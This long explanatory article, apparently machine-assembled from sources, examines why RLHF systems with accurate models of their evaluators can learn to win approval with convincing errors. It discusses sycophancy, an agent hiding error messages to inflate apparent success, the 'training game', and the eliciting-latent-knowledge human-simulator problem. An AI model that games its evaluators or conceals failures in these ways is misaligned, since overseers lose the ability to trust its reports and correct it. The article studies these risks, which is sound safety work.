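# Why a more accurate model of a human evaluator can make approval-seeking AI more dangerous

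## How AI systems are trained on human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to produce outputs that people, or a model of people's ratings, score highly. Developers use it for goals that are easy to recognize but hard to write as a formula, such as a helpful answer, a readable summary or a backflip. The reward depends on an evaluator, the person who judges the output, sometimes with the help of tools. Evaluators make mistakes, so the system can earn reward for an output that is wrong but looks right. Researchers disagree about how this problem changes as AI systems get better at predicting how people will judge them.

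RLHF is now one part of post-training, the work that follows a language model's initial training on text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer in the expected format, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers to problems such as those in mathematics. Developers train recent models on a mix of these kinds of feedback. Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on task-specific feedback together with human preference and safety signals, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) lists human and synthetic reward signals. Where no automatic check exists, developers still depend on people's judgments or on models that stand in for those judgments.

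### From comparisons to a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) popularized the method in its present form. The systems in the paper controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. A contractor watched two clips of a system's behavior, each lasting one to two seconds, and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. A neural network learned from these choices to score clips. This network, called the reward model, predicts the evaluator's ratings and takes the evaluator's place for most of training. Another network, the policy, chose the system's actions, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it toward actions that the reward model scored highly. Contractors continued to compare new clips as the policy improved.

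The reward model rests on a simple assumption about choice, the Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the Elo rating system in chess. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The predicted probability that the evaluator will pick A depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A leads by one point, and about 95% when A leads by three. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

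The reward model reduces the time people must spend evaluating the AI's behavior. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that accompanied the paper, the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience in the same period.

With language models, people compare answers to a prompt instead of clips, and the policy is the language model itself. Developers usually penalize the model for drifting too far from the one they started with. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that without this penalty, language models often end up producing nonsensical text that the reward model scores well. Some related methods skip the separate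 reward model and adjust the policy directly on the comparisons, but people's choices still determine what counts as good.

### True quality, ratings and training reward

There are three quantities here that can come apart. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, give them names, which they then use in an experiment on whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people. R* is true quality, what the developers actually want, such as the correctness of a program. R-human is the rating that an individual evaluator gives in practice, often in a hurry. R-train is the reward used in training, normally the output of a reward model fitted to such ratings. If all three sit on a common scale, the total error splits in two:

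R-train − R* = (R-train − R-human) + (R-human − R*)

The first bracket is the reward model's error, and the second is the evaluator's error. A perfect reward model makes R-train equal to R-human, which eliminates the reward model's error but leaves the evaluator's error unchanged. The total error may not shrink, because if a crude reward model fails to learn some human prejudice, a more accurate one will reproduce it.

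In one test from the 2017 work, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training and used a program as the evaluator, which always preferred the clip with the higher game score. Although this evaluator made no mistakes, the reward model captured only part of the goal. The policy for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. Anyone watching would have noticed the problem, and the researchers concluded that evaluators need to keep providing comparisons as the policy changes.

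In June 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was trained to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it, which fooled the evaluators. The reward model was right that people preferred those clips, so better prediction of the evaluators could not have fixed the problem. The clips lacked the information needed to judge the grasp correctly, and more comparisons through the same camera would have entrenched the mistake. The researchers instead added thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth. The system was far simpler than current language models, and the case doesn't show how often such errors happen now.

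Suppose an evaluator reviews 100 answers, 60 of them correct, and accepts 55 of the correct ones and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. The evaluator has approved 75% of the answers, but only 60% are correct, a gap of 15 percentage points. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers accepted as correct, is 50%. A reward model that predicts this evaluator perfectly will accept the same 75 answers, including the 20 wrong ones.

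Training can then make matters worse than the evaluator's own habits would suggest. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze this for sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. They assume an ideal reward model that reproduces people's preference probabilities exactly, and an ideal training process, which reweights the starting model's answers by a simple rule:

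new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly training favors higher reward. Suppose the starting model endorses a user's false belief in 30% of its answers, and evaluators prefer an endorsing answer to a correcting one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a one-point difference in reward. The trained policy then endorses the belief in 54% of its answers with β = 1, 76% with β = 2, and more than 98% with β = 5. Training can therefore turn a moderate preference among evaluators into nearly uniform behavior, even when the reward model captures that preference without error.

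Shapira and colleagues took questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. On those questions, generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one produced more sycophancy as the number of candidates grew. On the rest, the same procedure produced less, so optimizing for approval favored the truth on most of the questions. Public reward models contain both their evaluators' errors and errors of their own, so we can't tell from these results how much of the preference for agreement came from the evaluators.

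All of this assumes that R* exists independently of anyone's rating, which is not always true. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that annotators may be extending the designers' judgments, providing evidence about some fact, or exercising authority as representatives of the public. Ratings of a proof or a medical diagnosis are evidence, which can be misleading. But if a representative group decides how blunt a chatbot should be, its decision partly determines what a good answer is, and it is hard to say what would count as an evaluator's error. The dispute about approval-seeking AI is clearest for tasks where an answer is right or wrong regardless of who approves of it.

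### Random error, systematic error and Goodhart's law

Christiano and colleagues built human error into their reward model as a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Such errors favor neither output, so they average out over enough comparisons. Systematic errors, which evaluators make predictably in the same direction, do not average out. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain that independent errors centered on the right answer fade as the data grow, while a persistent shift in one direction remains and can enter the reward model, even if each rater works independently. They propose that prolonged distress among raters could cause such a shift. That is still a hypothesis, but the statistical point does not depend on it.

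Agreement between raters is a poor guide to whether their errors are random or shared. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63 to 77% in well-known RLHF projects, but some of that disagreement is harmless noise and some is honest difference of taste. Evaluators who share a misconception, like the viewers of the robot hand who all looked through the same camera, would agree with one another much more often.

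Systematic errors matter so much because training searches for high scores, and that search will find the errors. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once it becomes the target of optimization. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms by which this happens. The mildest, called regressional, needs only random noise. The highest score is partly luck, so the option chosen is slightly worse than its score suggests but still better than average. In the extremal variant, optimization leads to unfamiliar conditions where the measure no longer tracks the goal, which is roughly what happened in Pong.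 The adversarial variant involves another agent that has its own goals and acts on its knowledge of the measure.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization of the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal. Long tails, where very large errors are not vanishingly rare, make harm more likely. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls the harmful regime overoptimization, in which more training reward means strictly less true reward. In RLHF, the evaluator's average accuracy therefore matters less than it seems to. An evaluator may be right about nearly everything the starting model produces and still badly overrate a few unusual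 outputs, and the danger then depends on whether the policy can learn to produce them.

### Who predicts the evaluator

A human model is whatever a system has learned that lets it predict how people will judge or react. RLHF deliberately trains one, called the reward model, and the policy may contain another. The robot hand didn't need a human model because trial and error was enough. A language model, however, is first trained on an enormous amount of text written by people, and Casper and colleagues note that such models can imitate human tactics of persuasion and manipulation.

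A better human model brings R-train closer to R-human if it is in the reward model, but changes which outputs the policy can find if it is in the policy. Wen and colleagues observe that fooling people is harder for a policy than fooling a reward model, because training exposes the policy to R-train and never directly to R-human, so a trick that works on one must also work on the other. A trick that works only on the reward model is also less harmful, since people can see the bad output and reject it. As the reward model becomes more faithful to human judgment, though, the tricks that still fool it will increasingly be ones that people do not notice.

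A system can be approval-seeking in two senses. Training may have preserved the behaviors that won approval, much as natural selection preserves a moth's camouflage without any moth intending to hide. The robot hand's setup, for example, did not require it to represent a camera or a viewer. Alternatively, a system might have approval as an aim and choose its outputs accordingly. Casper and colleagues mention a scenario in which a system trained with RLHF comes to pursue the mechanism that administers the reward instead of the intended goal. In new situations, a system merely selected for approval repeats whatever worked in training, while one that aims at approval could use its model of humans to work out a new approach for an unfamiliar evaluator. Either kind of system can mislead people, so misleading behavior alone does not show that a model is trying to mislead.

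If the evaluator stays the same and the policy gets better at predicting their judgments, approval will presumably rise. This could be because the policy better understands what people are asking for and delivers it, or because it has found more wrong answers that they will accept. The approval rate alone looks the same in both cases. Does the gap between approval and correctness widen or narrow as the policy gets better at predicting its evaluators?

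## The argument that a better model of the evaluator raises the danger

The case for a widening gap rests on ordinary features of RLHF. It doesn't require a hostile system, or even one with aims of its own. There are four premises:

1. Evaluators make systematic errors, so there are kinds of wrong output that they predictably overrate.
2. Training selects outputs for the approval they win.
3. On some tasks, a wrong output wins more approval than the best honest output the system could give, such as an admission that it doesn't know.
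4. The system can find those wrong outputs and produce them.

If all four premises hold, training moves the system toward wrong outputs that people accept. Improving the policy's model of the evaluator doesn't change the first three premises, but it makes convincing errors easier to find. The simulated robot hand found its trick by trial and error, which works when a trick is easy to find by chance and the system can make many attempts. A system that can predict how people will judge a proof or a program doesn't need a lucky attempt, because it can compare many candidates by their likely reception before anyone sees them.

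### A worked example

Suppose that a system can solve 60% of the tasks it receives, and that it always gives the output its human model predicts will win the most approval. The evaluators approve 80% of plain correct answers and 95% of well-presented ones. They approve 30% of ordinary wrong answers, 90% of convincing wrong answers, and 40% of replies in which the system admits that it doesn't know. (The numbers are hypothetical.)

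A crude model of the evaluator predicts 35% approval for every wrong answer and ignores the effect of good presentation. Admitting ignorance gets 40%, so a system using this model does that on every task it can't solve, and evaluators never accept a wrong answer. Average approval is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64%.

With an accurate model of the evaluator, the system presents its correct answers well and gives convincing wrong answers to the tasks it can't solve. Approval rises to 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 90% = 93%, but the system still solves only 60% of the tasks. Evaluators now approve wrong answers on 36% of all tasks, and only 61% of the outputs they approve are correct.

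Of the 29-point rise in approval, 9 points come from better presentation of correct answers, which is harmless and probably welcome. The other 20 come from replacing admissions of ignorance with convincing errors. This harm comes from learning to tell convincing errors from ordinary ones, so some gains in predictive accuracy would not cause it. A system that learned that ordinary wrong answers get 30% approval rather than 35% would have a more accurate model of the evaluator but would behave exactly as before.

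Now suppose that the system can solve 90% of the tasks. With the accurate human model, accepted errors fall from 36% of tasks to 9%. In general,

accepted errors = share of tasks unsolved × share of wrong answers accepted

where the second factor covers unsolved tasks on which the system admits ignorance as zeros. Skill at the task shrinks the first factor and skill at predicting the judge raises the second, so the two pull in opposite directions.

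| Tasks solved | Human model | Approval | Accepted errors, as a share of all tasks | Approval minus correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Crude | 64% | 0% | 4 points |
| 60% | Accurate | 93% | 36% | 33 points |
| 90% | Crude | 76% | 0% | −14 points |
| 90% | Accurate | 94.5% | 9% | 4.5 points |

A system that improves in both respects moves from the top row to the bottom one. The gap between approval and correctness stays about the same size, but its sources change. In the top row, it comes from approved admissions of ignorance, partly offset by correct answers that evaluators reject. In the bottom row, it comes from accepted errors. Whether the more capable system is also more dangerous depends on how much harm an accepted error does. Per 100 tasks, the system gives 30 more correct answers and gets 9 errors past the evaluators, so it is worse overall only if an accepted error does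 more than about three times as much harm as a correct answer does good. An error is unlikely to be that harmful in a trivia answer, but quite likely to be in the design of a bridge.

Task skill helps because evaluators slightly prefer a good correct answer to a convincing wrong one, but it doesn't help where they hold a misconception. If they approve the true answer 20% of the time and a popular falsehood 90% of the time, an approval-seeking system with an accurate human model will give the falsehood even when it has worked out the truth.

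### Approval becomes a weaker check

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) imagine developers who use a highly capable AI system to design a city's mass transit network. The developers first run it on made-up city data, and the designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant think how much this should reassure the developers depends on whether the system used a model of humans to produce the designs. If it didn't, a design that looks good to people is probably good, since nothing in the process aimed at their approval. But a design produced with a model of humans partly reflects what people approve of, so their approval is no longer an independent audit.

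Approval is evidence of correctness only to the extent that evaluators approve correct answers more often than wrong ones. In the worked example, they approve 80% of plain correct answers and 30% of ordinary errors, so approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by about 2.7. For a system that answers every task without regard to the evaluators, approval raises the chance that an answer is correct from 60% to 80%. Evaluators approve 95% of polished correct answers and 90% of convincing errors, so for these answers approval multiplies the odds by only 1.06 and raises the chance from 60% to 61%.

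Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to studying past exams instead of the material, which makes the score a worse guide to what the student knows. They acknowledge that some of the problem remains without a human model, because developers who repeatedly reject and debug flawed designs may eventually keep a version whose flaws they can't see. But Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection to be much weaker than selection inside the system, since it happens only once per round of testing. They also warn that the knowledge needed to model people is close to the knowledge needed to manipulate them, so a bug in a system with a good human model could have worse results.

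A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and experiments suggest that language models used as judges often make the same ones. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites work by Zhou in which a policy trained against one judge learned to make incorrect answers more convincing without making them more accurate. These errors could also get past judges from other model families. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of automated checkers and cite an estimate that nine leading AI judges together provide only about two independent votes.

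However, a small amount of outside information can make a large difference. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned, over a long training run, to get an AI evaluator to answer "Yes" to incorrect solutions. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell sharply. When the researchers gave the evaluator the true answers for 1% of the prompts, accuracy did not collapse. Developers can do this only for tasks with some known answers, and people's judgment matters most on tasks without any.

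Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more research on systems that don't model humans at all, though they did not consider their case decisive. Garrabrant later debated the recommendation with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. It is hard to tell a system what people want without giving it some model of people. A transit network, for example, has to suit its passengers. Large language models already have such a model, so for them the practical issue is what training leads them to do with it.

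### Why accurate prediction includes the errors

Yudkowsky (2022) rejects the hope that a system that understands people well will see past their mistakes to what they really want. In point 20 of *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, he observes that human raters' errors are regular and can be described compactly, so a system can learn them. The best predictive model of people's ratings therefore also predicts their errors, including the higher scores they give to outputs that exploit those errors.

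Suppose that evaluators reward good answers but also overrate long ones. The hypothesis that they reward only quality predicts most of their ratings. Adding length improves the predictions and makes the hypothesis only slightly more complicated, so a good learner with enough data will add it. If the evaluators' mistakes were random, adding length would not improve the predictions, and a good learner would keep the simpler hypothesis. As a system gets better at predicting ratings, it will therefore learn more about the evaluators' systematic errors, because past a certain point little else is left to learn.

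Yudkowsky concludes that a system would kill its human operators if it perfectly learned and maximized what they reward. The worked example does not support a conclusion that strong. It depends on further claims in the list, including that a powerful enough system could get high reward by deceiving or replacing the people who assign it, and that such a system would consider options people had never thought of.

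Predicting errors is also different from pursuing them. The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes this distinction in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a dialogue that began when Eli Tyre asked for an explanation of point 20. Wentworth expects a capable system to form a concept of something such as human happiness, and a separate concept of the process that produces the ratings. Point 20 describes what would follow if the system optimized hard for ratings, but leaves open whether training would produce a system that does. Wentworth believes it would, because wherever happiness and high ratings call for different behavior during training, pursuing high ratings earns more reward.

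Researchers can accept the premise about human error and reject the conclusion. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) records the views of eight team members on Yudkowsky's list. One mostly agreed with point 20 but called it misleading, because a major hope is to build an oversight process that is smarter than the model and has errors the model can't easily exploit.

### Why training favors using the knowledge

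In *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra (2022) traces the incentive by imagining a company that trains a model called Alex with human feedback on a wide variety of tasks, until it can do scientific research by itself. Cotra expects Alex to understand its evaluators in detail, for fairly ordinary reasons. Ratings reveal what people notice and their biases, the company wants an assistant that understands people, and a model that can automate AI research will know how such training works. Alex would be like an English major who knows well how a professor's politics affect essay grades.

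Cotra then compares two strategies Alex could follow: being straightforwardly honest and obedient, or "playing the training game", which means making its behavior look as good as possible and disregarding the researchers' intentions whenever that earns more reward. Both earn the same reward when honesty wins the most approval, but playing the training game earns more when evaluators are mistaken. For example, if the Catholic Church had trained such a system in the 1400s, a version that discovered that the Earth goes around the Sun would probably have earned more reward by hiding it. Honesty can therefore earn at most the same reward as playing the training game, and only if training never includes a case where the system could tell that dishonesty would earn more.

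More careful evaluators would remove many of these cases, but according to Cotra, Alex's incentive would then shift toward whatever those evaluators still miss. Cotra worries that the strategy behind a few flattering answers in a laboratory would carry over to settings where the system has real power, and does not claim that the answers themselves would do much damage.

This argument is about which strategy earns more reward, but reward is not the only influence on what a neural network learns. Some people have suggested to Cotra that honesty may be a simpler or more natural strategy for training to find. Cotra finds this unconvincing, because training powerful enough to produce a world-changing system would also have to miss a strategy that consistently earns more reward. Cotra's reply is good when the model often has chances to gain reward by being dishonest. If those chances come up once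 in a million tasks, the difference in reward is tiny, and a preference for simpler strategies might well outweigh it.

Knowledge of the evaluator can also reduce dishonesty if developers set up training differently. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. They deliberately used a flawed reward that also rewarded the model for agreeing with wrong answers. Each prompt described how easily swayed the evaluator was, and the reward for false agreement varied accordingly. When the model was told at test time that the evaluator could not be swayed at all, the rate of false agreement was 22%, compared with 48% for models trained without the descriptions. The method worked in only six of nine training runs, and developers must be able to describe the evaluators'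 error in advance. Even so, the model used information about its evaluator to separate the error from the task, which is the reverse of what Cotra fears.

### A proof for evaluators who see only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a version of the argument for evaluators with incomplete information. Such an evaluator might see a log file but not everything that happened on the computer. The evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened and rates the work on that basis. Given unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF learns to maximize this apparent value, which can differ from the true value. For any policy,

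apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

If the policy that looks best is not the one that is best, it has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side must also be larger, which means that evaluators either overestimate this policy more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification, because the system gives up real performance to make a good impression. Their example is a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting going over past work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

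They also simulated an AI agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. An evaluator who finds no message in the log has to guess whether the agent skipped a step or tried it, failed and hid the failure. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough, hiding errors wins more approval than an honest attempt that might fail visibly. The agent's behavior switched at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted. In a second simulation, too much suspicion led the agent to produce long logs, which the evaluator disliked, just to prove that an installation had succeeded.

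The theorem is about policies that already maximize apparent value, so it describes the endpoint of optimization, not how quickly a real system gets there. A better human model presumably brings a system closer to that endpoint. Lang and colleagues note that apparent and true value would coincide if evaluators knew the system's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it. This suggests that the danger depends on how well the system can predict the evaluator relative to how well the evaluator can predict the system.

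### Whether slight errors do only slight harm

Wentworth argues that human ratings are wildly wrong about some kinds of outcome, and that "bias" is a misleading word for this because it suggests the ratings are approximately correct. Tyre had asked why a reward model that is a little off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic, since it seems that a system trained by evaluators who are right nearly all the time should end up nearly right. Wentworth agrees that a little off is fine, as long as the model is only a little off everywhere.

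A short calculation shows why "everywhere" matters. Suppose that ratings differ from true quality by at most ε for every possible output. Let A be the output with the highest rating and B the output that is truly best. Then

quality of A ≥ rating of A − ε ≥ rating of B − ε ≥ quality of B − 2ε

The highest-rated output is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one available, no matter how hard the system searches or how well it predicts the evaluators. There is no such guarantee if the error is small only on average. Suppose evaluators judge perfectly except on one output in 10,000, which is worthless but which they rate above everything else. A system that tries 10 outputs at random has a 0.1% chance of hitting such an output. With 10,000 tries, the chance is 63%. A system that can predict what evaluators overrate may find one on its first try, without a large search.

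Wentworth allows ratings to be less accurate for terrible outputs that also receive terrible ratings, because the system has no reason to choose them. Tyre adds that some situations are too unlikely to matter, but accepts that a powerful system will create situations nobody can list in advance.

Tyre remains doubtful about the more extreme outcomes, such as Wentworth's example of a system that locks its raters into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button. Tyre objects that training would heavily penalize this kind of behavior, probably before the system had a detailed model of the rating process, and that simple early lessons such as not hurting people might last. Wentworth answers that a system with an accurate model of its own training could tell simulated raters from real ones. It would behave well in the simulation because real people were rating it, and the same reasoning would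 lead it to seize the raters once it was outside the simulation. They disagree about whether simple early lessons survive later training, which thought experiments can't settle.

More recent experiments test the claim that rare errors can cause great harm. Some critics object to Yudkowsky's point 20 on the grounds that neural networks tolerate a lot of random mislabeling. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with systematic ones. They trained language models on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using an automatic checker with particular errors built in. Moderate random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final result. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write something that looked like computer code and make up its output. According to Gupta and Joshi's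 account, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an error-free checker. When the trigger word was "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%, because a model can say "Certainly" and then solve the problem properly.

The checker's initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. In one comparison, training collapsed with a checker that wrongly accepted answers on only one side of the true value, but only plateaued with a checker that wrongly accepted answers on both sides, even though the second checker made more errors.

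Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their 58 studies that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find the error and reproduce it. Policies often can't do this. In one study, weak programming tests inflated the training reward without affecting accuracy on separate tests, and the inflation did not grow over 800 training steps. In another, researchers planted eight biases in an AI judge. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

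This evidence supports the claim that discoverable errors matter more than frequent ones. It is weaker evidence about models of human evaluators. The checkers were programs or language models, the policies generally found the errors by trial and error, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used models from the Qwen family. A good model of people would presumably make their errors easier to discover, but none of these experiments varied how well the policy could predict a human judge.

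### Wentworth's window

A system's ignorance of how its evaluators work might even be useful. Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, considers a system that first learns from a large body of unlabeled data and forms a usable internal concept of human values, which Wentworth thought about 70% likely for a broad class of systems. Developers then train it on noisy ratings, which this concept predicts fairly well. If the ratings are too noisy to reveal how the raters arrive at them, the system gains nothing by searching for a better predictor. It would then use its concept of human values as a proxy for the ratings, even though the developers had intended the reverse.

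This can work only if the data are good enough to suggest human values but too crude to reveal the details of the rating process. Wentworth warned that there might be no data that meet both conditions, and gave this route a 10 to 20% chance of success if the system did have the right concept, or about 10% overall. The main failure Wentworth expected was that training would optimize the system to look as if it worked.

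The crude human model in the worked example sits inside such a window. It keeps the system honest only until something teaches the system to tell convincing errors from ordinary ones. As systems get better at modeling people, they can infer more about the raters from fewer and noisier ratings, so the window narrows even if the data stay the same. A language model may also have much of that knowledge before it receives any ratings, because the text it learns human values from also describes how people misjudge things. A model that answers by predicting what a person would say, known as a human simulator, could then fit the ratings at least as well as one that reports what it has worked out.

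## Answering truthfully versus predicting what a human would say

A system can learn to repeat people's mistakes without any wish to deceive them or win their approval. This can happen whenever the true answers in its training data are also the answers people would give. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a system to report what it has worked out, including things its evaluators can't check.

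### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the problem with a thought experiment about a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery, and a camera shows the owners the room. Many of the system's plans are too complicated for people to follow, so the owners judge each plan by what the camera will show.

The system's predictor takes the current footage and a proposed plan and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate the predicted footage, and a search picks the plan whose footage they would rate highest. Some plans lead to footage that looks good even though the diamond has been stolen. A thief might swap the diamond for a fake, or block the camera with a screen that shows a picture of the room. A predictor that gets the footage right in such cases must represent the tampering somewhere in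 its calculations. This information, which the footage doesn't show, is the predictor's latent knowledge.

The developers could attach a second network, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, so they use simple plans, including some with obvious tampering. They hope the reporter will also answer correctly when they can't tell what happened.

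Two different reporters would score perfectly in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the plan and the predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

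| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief takes the diamond from behind a screen | The diamond | No | Yes |

The training cases are like those in the top two rows, so the developers can't tell from them which reporter they have. The two reporters answer differently only when the footage would fool a person. If the developers have the simulator, the search will again favor plans that tamper with the camera, because the reporter's answers make those plans look safe.

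### When the simulator is easier to learn

Predictable mistakes in the training answers favor the simulator over the direct translator, because only the simulator reproduces them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every system that earns the maximum reward must be an "evaluation simulator", which gives the evaluator's best guess as its answer. The paper also proves that even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that has no preference among equally capable systems may still produce the simulator. Its example is a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer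 would say. The two predictions differ when code has flaws too subtle for the engineer to find.

This second theorem shows that correct feedback can't guarantee honesty, but not how often training would go wrong. Real training methods are biased toward some solutions over others. Neural networks tend to learn simpler solutions first, so the outcome depends a lot on which reporter is simpler.

Christiano and colleagues explain that the direct translator needs a rule for each human concept, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. The translator is probably simpler if the predictor is small or already uses human concepts. But the translation rules may become more complicated as the predictor grows and represents the world in less familiar ways, while the human reasoning that the simulator has to model stays the same.

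The simulator can become shorter than the translator if the predictor already models people. Suppose, for illustration, that the translation rules take 10,000 bits to specify and a model of human reasoning takes a million. The translator is then 100 times shorter than the simulator. But if the predictor already contains the model of human reasoning, the simulator only has to locate and use it, which might take 1,000 bits. The simulator is then ten times shorter than the translator, even though the evaluators and their answers haven't changed. A better human model can therefore increase the danger by changing what a system learns from correct answers, as well as by helping it find persuasive wrong ones.

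Christiano lists this reuse of an existing human model as a reason for concern in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021). He says many machine learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment instead expect capable models to generalize honestly. They hope that answering as well as it can is a natural thing for a model to learn. This seems most plausible for systems whose internal concepts are close to ours, which may include language models, since they learn largely from human writing.

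The simulator may be simpler even if the system has no ready-made model of people. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021), Christiano describes a system that answers questions by predicting what a camera would record, then inferring which situation, described in human concepts, best explains the recording. The system needs to know how people picture the world, but not how they behave. This method may be simpler than a direct mapping between the system's concepts and unfamiliar human ones, but it gives wrong answers whenever the recording is misleading.

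### Better labels

An obvious remedy is to train on cases where the developers know the true answer but an ordinary observer would be fooled. In one version that Christiano and colleagues consider, a trusted person operates the vault and tries to trick other people. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who checks only three of the others will think that nothing is wrong. If the operator supplies the training answer, the direct translator will match it but a reporter that imitates the observer won't.

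A reporter could still pass this test by imitating a more thorough person, one who checks all 100 weaknesses. It would fail only when the tampering relies on something outside human understanding, such as an unknown physical effect that corrupts the camera's memory. The developers can't write training examples of this tampering because they don't know the effect exists.

AI assistants could extend what people understand, and Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants would be honest. Even so, training a network to predict something may be much easier than producing an explanation people can follow. For example, a network might learn to predict how proteins fold long before anyone could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The vault's predictor could then model some tampering that even the best-informed human wouldn't recognize, and a reporter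 that simulates that human would miss it too.

Each of these remedies makes the simulated person better informed, so fewer plans can fool the reporter. But they are a general solution only if people's understanding keeps up with the predictor's.

### Penalties on the reporter

If developers can't tell the two reporters apart by their answers, they could look at how each one works. The Alignment Research Center, which published the diamond problem, held a contest for proposals in early 2022. Its *ELK prize results* reports that the center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honorable mentions, but had a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals.

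One family of proposals would penalize a reporter if its internal calculations help predict human beliefs. A simulator has to do much the same reasoning as a person, so a second network that reads its calculations should be able to predict other things about people, such as how sure they would be of an answer. The direct translator should be less useful for this. However, a simulator with scrambled calculations would escape the penalty, because it gives the same answers but the second network can't extract anything useful from it. Scrambling adds some complexity, but if simulation is much simpler than translation, the scrambled simulator is still simpler than the translator.

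Other proposals would penalize the time a reporter takes to answer. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the translator can look up the result, while the simulator has to infer it from the footage. But human-style reasoning about the training cases may be faster than looking something up in an enormous predictor. Christiano and colleagues thought this approach more promising than most, because they couldn't rule out that some set of training questions would be hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage.

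As a third approach, developers could penalize a reporter whose answer jumps when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. For example, across a series of thefts, a thief might raise the screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The thefts are nearly identical, but the simulator switches from "no" to "yes" as soon as the screen becomes too fast to see. The penalty fails if the predictor stores facts as something like sentences, because adding the word "not" would barely change its internal state even when it describes a very different situation.

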